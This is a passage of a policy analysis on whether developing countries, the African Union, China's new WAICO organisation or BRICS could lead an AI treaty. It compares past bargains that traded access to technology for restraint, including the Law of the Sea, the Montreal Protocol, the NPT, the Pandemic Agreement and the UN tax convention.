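The Group of 77 is better placed to open talks than to write the treaty. It has the votes, works in the forum where they would count, and needs to agree only on a short mandate. It is poorly suited to drafting because its chair changes every year, its consensus rule removes the specific wording a treaty needs, and China would be negotiating both as a supporter of the group and as a potential donor.

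The African Union is a better source for the first draft than the Group of 77. It has permanent staff, lawyers who have prepared treaties before, and a way to get heads of state to commit to a text. All its members would be recipients under most versions of the access agenda, so their interests conflict less, though they are still far from agreement. A lead country could then defend the draft in New York with 54 votes behind it, about two fifths of the Group of 77's total. The Malabo Convention is a reason to doubt African governments' follow-through more than their ability to draft a treaty, since they did finish and adopt that text.

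The timing in 2027 favours a common African draft. The African Union has made new technologies part of its theme for the year. If the Group of 77 keeps to its usual rotation, an African country will take over the chair in January, in time for the second Global Dialogue in May and the review in September. That government could then present the draft and coordinate the group's response to it. The Commission would first have to finish the position that the Peace and Security Council was still waiting for in April 2026, and extend it beyond broad principles to specify who must provide what.

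## Do China's new AI organisation and BRICS already fill this role?

If African governments finish a treaty draft in 2027, several of them will already have signed a different AI treaty. Ten African countries were among the 29 that signed the agreement founding WAICO, China's new AI organisation, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Chinese premier Li Qiang had proposed it only a year earlier, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

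WAICO resembles India's Solar Alliance in design. Each has a founding treaty, a headquarters in the country that launched it, and programmes that require little of members. China has therefore already set up roughly the kind of AI organisation that India had the experience to build.

### The founding agreement

According to Magliveras (2026), an international law professor who examined the agreement's main articles, WAICO's purposes are for members to develop human-centric AI that is available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for it, narrow the gap in access, and deal with its risks together. The organisation covers only civilian AI.

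WAICO's functions are more practical. It is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, and to support capacity-building and open-source development. It is also supposed to coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to bring this work closer to the UN's. Under the matching scheme, a health ministry in Lesotho might describe the X-ray software it needs, and suppliers in China or Brazil could respond, presumably negotiating the price directly with the ministry.

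All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would then be enough. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two thirds.)

China therefore has no veto in the Council. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also launched, it holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. Its influence over WAICO is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying much of the money and staff.

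WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts countries into ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from companies, individuals and outside bodies. The Council must approve these gifts, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. If the Council approved, a Chinese AI company could help fund the organisation that coordinates its customers' technical standards.

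Any state can apply to join WAICO, and its Council decides on applications. If the Council's ordinary voting rule applies, no single member could keep India out, including Pakistan, which has signed. That would make WAICO easier to join than the Council of Europe's convention, where one party can block a newcomer. SESEC reports that WAICO's Council can also admit non-members as observers. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but it must still pay what it owes.

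### Signatures and ratifications

Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Fewer than a third of them signed the WAICO agreement there. Eight more countries signed soon afterwards. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that five of these, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at a meeting on 31 July. The table uses SESEC's regional grouping, which counts Russia as part of Asia.

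| Region | Signatories on 16 July 2026 | Signatories by early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 37 |

By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

India is not on the August list, and neither are the United States, Nigeria, Egypt or any EU country. About 30 of the 37 signatories, counting China, belong to the Group of 77, and they make up less than a quarter of the bloc. About 40 of the group's members endorsed India's summit declaration, although endorsing a voluntary text is easier than signing a treaty. But South Africa and Pakistan, which are on the August list, did not endorse India's declaration.

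These countries had only signed the agreement, though SESEC calls them members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. No second ratification had been reported by early December, so the agreement was probably not yet in force.

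WAICO could start with three members, a very low threshold given that the Solar Alliance needed fifteen. Magliveras worries that it could then turn into a bilateral arrangement, because two of the three would be enough for a quorum. Those two would both have to agree on a decision, since it needs a two-thirds majority, although Magliveras says one vote could carry it.

The low threshold also gives developing countries a chance to shape the organisation's rules by joining early. The first members will adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, and set the scale of contributions. If Kenya and South Africa ratified next and all three members attended, they could outvote China on rules that later members would inherit. They would probably not risk a quarrel with the host, but they would still have more influence over those rules than governments that join later.

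### Aims, duties and delivery

The WAICO agreement does little to turn the access agenda into law. The only duty Magliveras identifies for members is to pay their contributions. Wider access to technology is one of the organisation's purposes and capacity-building is one of its functions, but he describes no obligation to supply compute, train anyone or license a model. Benefit-sharing is covered even less directly, through the general aim of making AI available to all. A poor country that ratifies would have to pay contributions without gaining a legal right to receive anything from WAICO.

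WAICO's members are also to address risks collectively and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Magliveras describes no mandatory testing, incident reports or limits on what models can do. The Council could set up a working group to draft such rules. Magliveras also suggests that WAICO might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but this seems doubtful, because an international organisation can bind its members only where its founding treaty allows it to, and most of the functions he lists are to coordinate, promote and build consensus.

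WAICO has one advantage over a draft from the Group of 77, in that China, a possible donor, has already accepted it. China could promise other members a fixed number of chip-hours without waiting for the United States. A short protocol would be enough, but nothing suggests that China has offered one.

China's offers so far are national promises outside the treaty, so China could change them without breaking it. At the July conference, Xi Jinping announced AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system for weather warnings, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak think tank. China had already promised AI training for developing countries in 2024, before it proposed WAICO.

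WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote about it, and in November the foreign ministry was still talking about getting it running. There is no sign that it has trained anyone or supplied any compute. China's planning agency did publish a collection of successful AI projects covering more than 20 countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The article also summarises a July discussion among unnamed experts, where one suggestion was that China had done more for capacity-building by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

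### An answer to developing countries or a channel for China?

Xi presented WAICO as a way "to answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). After China ratified the agreement, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, described developing countries as seriously underrepresented in AI governance.

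The demand for capacity-building is real, though China has an obvious interest in this account. The consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's priorities match the governments'. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. This gives the organisation some legitimacy, though it remains separate from the UN.

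American policy may also have helped China. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, argues that sudden changes in the rules on foreign access to American models make China look like the more predictable partner. Predictability matters to a government choosing a system for its hospitals, because it may depend on the supplier for ten years.

Critics think WAICO will spread Chinese rules along with Chinese technology. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing institution. By training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards, it can make China's approach seem normal, and its members can then promote that approach in more influential forums. Caster objects to the approach because it favours state control of information over human rights.

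Blablová expects standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. If a tax ministry trains its staff on a free Chinese model, builds a helpline with it and buys tools that work with it, its next tender will probably specify the same formats, even if WAICO never adopts a standard. The ministry's diplomats might then support those formats in an international standards body because changing them would be expensive at home.

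The agreement leaves room for both routes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, puts harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. But open models are a weak means of control. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese companies cannot charge a lasting premium for models they give away. A country that runs an open model on its own machines depends less on its supplier than a country that rents a closed American model. Chinese data centres, cloud services and maintenance contracts would create more dependence than the models.

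Weak safeguards in some Chinese models may be a more immediate problem. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese and other models. Many WAICO members are likely to use Chinese models in public services, so they would have a direct interest in such testing.

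Others doubt that WAICO will do much. Blablová calls it mostly an "institutionalized container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, speakers considered it more for show than a source of clear commitments. They also noted how few African countries took part, although African countries made up about a third of the original signatories.

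The evidence up to December fits the sceptics' view best. WAICO had no programme of its own, and the agreement does not require one by any date. But the organisation was less than five months old, and the Solar Alliance took about two years after its launch to bring its treaty into force.

### BRICS

Unlike WAICO, BRICS includes both India and China. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They put the UN at the centre and asked for access and capacity-building for developing countries, while insisting on national regulation and digital sovereignty. Li Qiang proposed WAICO less than three weeks later.

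Magliveras notes a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS and its 2025 statement. The two groups do share members. By early August, Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran had signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not.

India took over the BRICS chair in 2026, and the group's leaders issued their New Delhi Declaration in September. Like February's AI summit declaration, it is not binding. BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its declarations need every member's agreement, which the foreign ministers failed to reach in May.

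That makes BRICS useful for finding out what India and China will both accept, but poorly suited to securing compute or money. WAICO will at least have an annual meeting, a budget and staff once its agreement takes effect.

### India's absence

The most likely reasons for India's absence from WAICO are inferences from its wider policy, not official explanations. One is rivalry with China, because signing would have meant accepting a Chinese organisation as a voice for developing countries on AI, five months after India hosted a summit to show that it could lead them itself. Another possible reason is India's place in the US-led Pax Silica alliance.

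Pakistan's role may also have mattered. Its deputy prime minister signed the agreement in person, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). India has long refused to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, partly because one of its routes crosses territory in Kashmir that India claims and Pakistan controls. SESEC likens WAICO to that programme.

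India could still join WAICO. It helped to found two development banks with headquarters in China: the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, of which Pakistan is also a founding member, and the New Development Bank in Shanghai. But both banks gave India a guaranteed share of the votes and access to large loans, and the New Development Bank's first president was Indian. WAICO would give India one vote among dozens and so far offers no money. India would have more reason to join, or to become an observer, if WAICO had resources to distribute and India could help decide who received them.

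India's choice adds to a concern, raised by several participants in the July discussion, that WAICO and Pax Silica would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. Pax Silica grew to 24 signatories at its June summit, and the new partners included Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. All five belong to the Group of 77, whose members are now joining both initiatives.

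Countries can join more than one of these groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. The greater danger for the Group of 77 is that members who rely on Chinese training or American chips may become unwilling to support a common text that would require too much of their supplier. Because the group decides by consensus, one member's objection could block the text.

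### What India and China could agree on

A text on AI from the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group that includes India and China, gives some idea of what both countries could support. As reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, it calls for members to support one another's AI investment projects "on a voluntary basis", balance development with security, and coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" while respecting national sovereignty. WAICO's agreement gives that organisation almost exactly the same task.

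India belongs to the SCO but does not necessarily accept every sentence in its declarations. It has kept its name off passages that endorse the Belt and Road. It seems to object more to WAICO than to the SCO's wording, since it was the only one of the ten countries in the SCO in 2025 that had not signed the WAICO agreement by August.

Most of the SCO wording is close to India's position. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to shape its own AI, and China made respect for sovereignty a principle of its 2023 initiative. Both governments want the UN to have a central role and prefer to offer help voluntarily. They could probably agree on a UN text that supported training, open models and local data without requiring fixed contributions.

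India and China could also work on some practical projects without settling who leads. India's Impact Commons and the Chinese planning agency's collection both describe AI projects that other countries might copy. If the two used the same format, a ministry in Senegal could compare Indian and Chinese tools by cost, staffing and results. India and China could also contribute to shared AI tests in languages that neither country's developers serve well.

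India and China would find it much harder to agree on where to put a treaty's secretariat, whose technical standards to use, and whether China should pay as a rich country. Because both governments value sovereignty highly, they might well remove any right for outsiders to inspect frontier models. A text they wrote together could attract most developing countries and still contain few duties on access or safety.

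Brazil and Kenya may be better placed to write a stricter draft. Both have signed the WAICO agreement and joined India's September declaration on multilateralism, so they can work with both China and India. They each have fewer AI companies to protect than India or China, and would gain from firm commitments on compute and training.

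## What do earlier treaties show about trading access for restraint?

A draft from Brazil and Kenya would seek legal commitments from the states whose companies own a new technology, as developing countries have done since the 1970s. In return, they have sometimes agreed not to make or use something dangerous. The treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons contain such bargains, and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement would trade virus samples for vaccines. In the Law of the Sea and the planned UN tax convention, poorer countries offered much less and relied mainly on their votes, so those two are the closest precedents for treaty negotiations that the Group of 77 opened by majority vote.

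### The Law of the Sea

In the 1970s, governments expected companies to start mining metals from the deep seabed fairly soon. According to Stoll's *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (1995), they believed only a few companies and research institutes, all in industrialised countries, could develop the machinery. The UN General Assembly had declared in 1970 that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries understood this to mean they should take part in the mining as well as share the revenue.

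Industrialised states wanted an international body that would only issue licences, while developing countries wanted one that would do the mining itself. Under the compromise, a company applying to mine had to survey an area large enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, would then choose one half and reserve it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company.

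The Enterprise would have had a site but no machines, so the drafters added a duty to transfer technology. Each company had to promise, in its contract with the Authority, to supply the Enterprise with the technology the company was using if the Enterprise could not get it on the open market. The company would have been paid on "fair and reasonable" terms, but it could not have refused. It had to make the same promise to developing countries that wanted to mine the reserved half. The promise would have lapsed ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

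Developing countries strongly influenced the drafting of this text. Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the committee on the seabed, and in 1977 he issued a draft that moved a Norwegian-brokered compromise towards the Group of 77's position. The chief American negotiator rejected it. Later drafts included concessions, but the United States still voted against the convention when the conference adopted it in April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained. President Reagan gave six reasons for refusing to sign, including, as Stoll notes, the compulsory transfer of private technology.

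Over the next decade, developing countries supplied nearly all of the 60 ratifications the convention needed, and its mining rules were about to take effect without most of the states able to mine. The Secretary-General had begun informal talks on a new deal in 1990. In July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

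The 1994 agreement cancelled the duty to transfer technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate. The agreement also released governments from paying for the Enterprise's first mine. It divided the Authority's 36-member Council into chambers, and a majority in any chamber can block an important decision. Four of the Council's seats go to states with the largest investments in seabed mining, so three of those states can block a decision that the other 33 members want.

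India gained from some of these changes, although it had negotiated the original convention as a member of the Group of 77. It had invested early in exploring the seabed and has held one of the investors' seats.

The new terms brought in most of the industrialised states. Germany, France, Japan, Russia and Britain joined between 1994 and 1997, as did China, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. The repealed duty still comes up in American politics, in the claim that the convention would force the United States to hand sensitive equipment to its adversaries. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* responds that the 1994 agreement removed compulsory transfers.

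Developing countries have received very little from the seabed. Nobody had mined it commercially by 2025, and the International Seabed Authority (2022) notes that its secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions until the Enterprise can operate independently. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, outside the Authority. Poorer countries probably lost less from the 1994 concession than it appears, because, as Stoll explains, mining had become less attractive and the technology easier to buy.

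Another technology clause in the convention survived. It lets a coastal state require foreign fishing fleets to train its people and transfer fishing technology in return for access to its waters. Stoll cites the diplomat M.C.W. Pinto, who observed that developing countries mostly asked for technology where they controlled a resource and had something to offer in return. They controlled their fishing grounds but not the deep seabed, where they had only a legal principle and a voting majority.

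### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Industrialised countries, which consumed most CFCs, did most of the drafting, under the UN Environment Programme and its Egyptian head, Mostafa Tolba. The original text required parties to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. The parties also agreed to "facilitate" aid for alternative technology but named no sum.

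India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, even though it offered them a ten-year delay. Each used very little CFC per person, but together they had more than a third of the world's people, and both expected to make many more refrigerators. Using CFCs in those refrigerators could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere. India insisted on money and access to substitutes before it would join.

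The parties met that demand in London in June 1990 by creating a fund with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. The US government had opposed new money until shortly before the meeting.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of complying with the treaty. A refrigerator factory that has to replace its CFC equipment can claim for the new equipment and for retraining its workers, but not for an expansion it wanted anyway. Donors contribute on a scale based on their UN dues. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on the executive committee. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group.

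The London text also linked developing countries' duties to the help they received, stating that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" funding and technology transfer. A country that is not getting enough help can notify the other parties, who cannot start compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Donors have kept paying into the Montreal Protocol's fund, which has raised more than $4 billion, and governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. China and India both ended general CFC production before their 2010 deadline, and every UN member state has joined the protocol. But in the 2010s scientists traced new emissions of a banned CFC to eastern China, and these fell after the authorities there cracked down.

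Technology was harder to get than money. The protocol requires parties to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and most favourable conditions, but private companies owned the patents. When Indian manufacturers wanted to make one of the main substitutes, the patent owners asked for a very high price, a majority stake or limits on exports.

The protocol also had advantages unrelated to the fund. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes. The US government estimated that the benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times the costs. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so India and China would have lost export markets by staying out.

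### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offered technology on much vaguer terms. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it and in August 1967 submitted identical texts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, of which India was a member. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise never to acquire them and would accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

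During the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, Mexico helped strengthen Article IV, on access to peaceful nuclear technology, and proposed what became the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate on disarmament. So a developing country without nuclear weapons influenced a draft by two superpowers. But neither clause specifies a sum of money or a deadline, and the treaty has no fund to support them.

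India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964 and could keep its weapons, while India would have had to give up the option of building them permanently. Indian governments have called this division discriminatory ever since. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

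The main exporters of nuclear technology reacted by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export limits outside the treaty. Many developing countries complain that these limits restrict the exchange Article IV promised them, and that they had no part in writing the rules. The suppliers answer that the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and that Article IV protects only activities consistent with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons.

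Some of the promised help does arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency supports cancer treatment, crop research, training and other work in about 150 countries. Its technical cooperation fund has a target of roughly €90 million a year, but contributions are voluntary.

India got access without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, after India negotiated a nuclear deal with the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from its main restriction. India could then buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and opening only its civilian facilities to inspection. Countries that had renounced the bomb for the same access had reason to feel cheated. But India had waited 34 years since its first nuclear test, and by then the United States wanted it as a partner. A smaller country that stayed outside the treaty would probably not have got an exemption.

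The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 parties. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start, and France and China joined in 1992. Their membership is weak evidence that leading states would join a treaty on frontier AI, because the NPT let these five keep their nuclear weapons while barring other parties from acquiring them. Limits on frontier AI would mostly restrict the United States and China.

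### The Pandemic Agreement

Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, which often come from countries that cannot make vaccines. Those countries want a share of the products in return. The Pandemic Agreement calls this exchange Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS.

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated its pandemic agreement under two co-chairs, one from South Africa and one from the Netherlands. A French diplomat later replaced the Dutch co-chair. The United States left the talks in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. In a committee vote on 19 May 2025, 124 countries supported the agreement, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The World Health Assembly adopted it the next day.

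A manufacturer that joined the exchange would sign a binding contract with the WHO. In a pandemic, it would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The agreement is weaker on know-how, since it defines technology transfer as something companies undertake "willingly".

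Governments left the detailed rules of the exchange to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. Negotiators missed their first deadline. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing from a German political foundation.

The African Group has been one of the main drafters of the annex. In July it proposed a design for the system, and the European Union proposed another. Both designs include binding contracts, existing sequence databases and a laboratory network that the WHO would coordinate. Buder reports that the two differ over where to keep the samples and data, on what conditions to share them, and when a user starts to owe something in return. The timing is crucial because if a company could download a sequence before signing anything, the WHO might have no contract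 to enforce.

The two sides also disagree about the contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, many from the African Group, submitted draft standard contracts. If the annex included these, every manufacturer would face the same terms. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate with each company, which would give large companies more room to bargain.

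Negotiators made slow progress during the autumn. Their September session ended without consensus, although delegations saw their positions converging (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Some thought the stakes were too high to rush. One of the original agreement's negotiators was more worried about the delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, the French co-chair of the original talks, joined the leadership of the annex negotiations (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

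The latest target for finalizing the annex is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Because the annex was unfinished, the agreement had no parties as of early December 2026, and no company was obliged to supply vaccines under it.

African countries have avoided the NPT's weakness, because they will not have to share samples under the agreement until the terms for vaccines are settled. But they have no guaranteed supply if a pandemic starts before then. The American withdrawal is less damaging here than it would be in many treaties, because the promises about vaccines would be in contracts with companies. An American manufacturer could in principle sign one even if its government stayed out of the agreement.

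### The UN tax convention

The tax convention is the best recent example of developing countries opening negotiations over the objections of rich ones. Traditional tax rules depend on a company's physical presence, so a digital company can earn a lot in a country where it has no office or staff and owe little tax there. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has led recent efforts to change those rules. Lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse, equal to 49% of their public health budgets, according to figures in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

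The African Group, led by Nigeria, introduced a resolution in 2022 that started UN discussions on the subject. The group then won a series of votes.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | British amendment to remove the word "convention" | 55 | 107 | 16 |
| November 2023 | Committee approves work towards a framework convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| December 2023 | General Assembly adopts the same resolution | 111 | 46 | 10 |
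| August 2024 | Drafting committee approves the terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| November 2024 | General Assembly committee approves them | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| December 2024 | General Assembly adopts them | 119 | 9 | 43 |
| February 2025 | Amendment to require consensus in the talks | 42 | 98 | 10 |

The British amendment would have left governments free to agree on something weaker than a treaty. Nigeria told the committee that the amendment would keep developing countries on the margins of tax talks, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. Switzerland warned in the same debate that a simple-majority process could produce rules that many countries would not implement. The UN General Assembly's *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2023) records the Assembly's vote a month later.

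Opposition shrank during 2024. Tax Journal reported only eight votes against the terms of reference that August. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* shows that Argentina had joined the opponents by November. The African Group did not persuade the EU's members, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, to support the treaty, but they abstained in the Assembly's final vote, according to the accountancy firm EY (2025).

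The United States withdrew on 3 February 2025, the first day of the committee's organisational session. The American delegate objected to the move away from consensus and said that his government "intends to reject the outcomes" (Shrier (2025), in *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*). He invited other countries to join the United States in opposition.

The talks continued without the United States. The remaining delegations elected an Egyptian chair, with vice-chairs from countries including Nigeria, India, China and Germany, and defeated the European proposal to require consensus. They must still try to reach agreement. If they fail, a simple majority is generally enough, but decisions on the substance of a protocol need a two-thirds majority, according to EY's *UN intergovernmental negotiating committee on Tax Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation*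 (2025).

By August 2026, governments were negotiating three draft texts: a framework convention, a protocol on cross-border services and a protocol on tax disputes. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) described the August talks as an important procedural gain for African negotiators, but not a breakthrough on substance. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), written from a campaigning perspective, criticizes the draft convention for lacking rules to ensure compliance and says its article on the fair division of taxing rights still needs to be made operational.

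A revised draft followed on 16 November but left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In early December, negotiators were in Nairobi for their sixth session, due to end on the 10th. Three more sessions are due in 2027, before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

Unlike a treaty on sharing compute, the convention could be useful even if the United States never joins, because governments can tax sales in their own territory. American retaliation is still a serious risk, since national taxes on digital services have already caused friction with Washington.

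### What went with success

The Montreal Protocol after 1990 is the only one of these treaties under which poorer countries accepted restraint, received substantial help and worked with the technologically leading states as partners. The table lists the conditions that might explain this.

| Treaty | States with most power to weaken it by staying out | Help for developing countries | Duties phased by capacity | Technologically leading states |
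|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea, 1982 text | Industrialised states with mining technology | Compulsory sale of technology and money for one mine | No | Mostly stayed out |
| Law of the Sea after 1994 | The same states | Market purchases and joint ventures | No | Most joined, but not the United States |
| Montreal Protocol after 1990 | Large CFC producers and future producers, including India and China | Fund with agreed contributions and shared control | Ten-year delay | All joined |
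| NPT | States able to build a bomb | General promise and voluntary aid | No, two permanent classes | All recognised nuclear powers joined |
| Pandemic Agreement | States with vaccine makers and states with samples | Share of production, by contract | Not settled | The United States left |
| Tax convention | The United States and other homes of multinationals | More tax revenue | Not settled | The United States left |

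The change between 1987 and 1990 is the best evidence that a fund matters. India and China could have had the ten-year delay from the start, and the 1987 text already restricted trade with outsiders. They joined after the other parties added money and linked it to their obligations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the parties also agreed in London to phase out CFCs completely, which made a new CFC factory a much worse investment.

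India and China's threat to stay out worked because their absence would have hurt the donors. In the seabed talks, the states that could do without the treaty were the ones that owned the mining machines, and they got it rewritten. India's long absence from the NPT shows that staying out can also benefit a country that others want as a partner, but India waited more than three decades for that benefit.

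Donors and recipients both cared about who controlled the money, and either group could block a decision by the Montreal Protocol's fund. The voting chambers in the 1994 seabed agreement gave countries that had invested in seabed mining a similar power. If developing countries used their numbers to take control of an AI fund, the fund might have little money to distribute.

Delayed obligations seem to work best when the delay has an end date. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and then held them to the same rules, so a Chinese factory owner knew when the equipment would have to be retired. The NPT divided states into two classes and set no date for ending the division, which was the core of India's objection. Developing countries could reasonably ask for extra time to meet testing or reporting duties under an AI treaty, but permanently allowing only some states to build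 frontier AI would invite the same refusal.

Five treaties are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The Montreal Protocol met nearly all of them, but its problem was also cheaper to solve than the others. Its early success would have been much less likely if replacing CFCs had cost the donors trillions of dollars.

### How AI differs

AI has even fewer important suppliers than the ozone treaty had to cover. That can make talks easier, since the United States and China could together regulate nearly the whole frontier, but it can also make one country's absence very damaging. The Montreal fund could have survived losing a medium-sized donor, but a global compute pool could hardly work without the United States.

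Developing countries are also in a weaker position than India and China were in 1990. CFCs were an old technology that a middle-income country could manufacture by itself, so a country that stayed out of the treaty was a threat to the ozone layer. Very few countries could train a frontier AI model, so the major AI states would lose little if the others refused to promise not to train one.

AI changes much faster than the subjects of these treaties, so a ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would be extremely long. Ten years before December 2026, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Seabed negotiators, by contrast, made the mistake of writing detailed rules for an industry that did not arrive when they expected.

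The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution to the problem of updating treaties quickly. Its parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without waiting for each country to ratify the change. Since 1990 such a vote has needed the support of two thirds of the parties, including majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The parties have used this procedure repeatedly as the science and the substitutes improved. It would be harder to use for AI because the tests that define a dangerous model may become obsolete, whereas chemicals can be measured in tonnes.

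Private ownership is a problem in all five cases, but it is especially difficult in AI. Stoll suggests that most of the Law of the Sea's other technology clauses caused little dispute because they placed duties on states and did not directly affect private companies. The seabed clause affected companies' contracts and became one of the main causes of a deadlock that lasted more than ten years. The patent waiver for vaccines met similar resistance.

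Later negotiators found less confrontational ways to deal with companies. The Montreal fund helps factories pay for new equipment, and the Pandemic Agreement would rely on contracts that manufacturers sign with the WHO. Under either arrangement, companies keep ownership of their know-how. Leading AI companies might sell computing time or access to a model on such terms, but if they shared their model weights and training methods, competitors could copy them immediately. The AI companies would have much more to lose than a chemical company does when it sells a refrigerant, so the price would be higher.

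## Who is asking for rules on frontier AI, and do developing countries support them?

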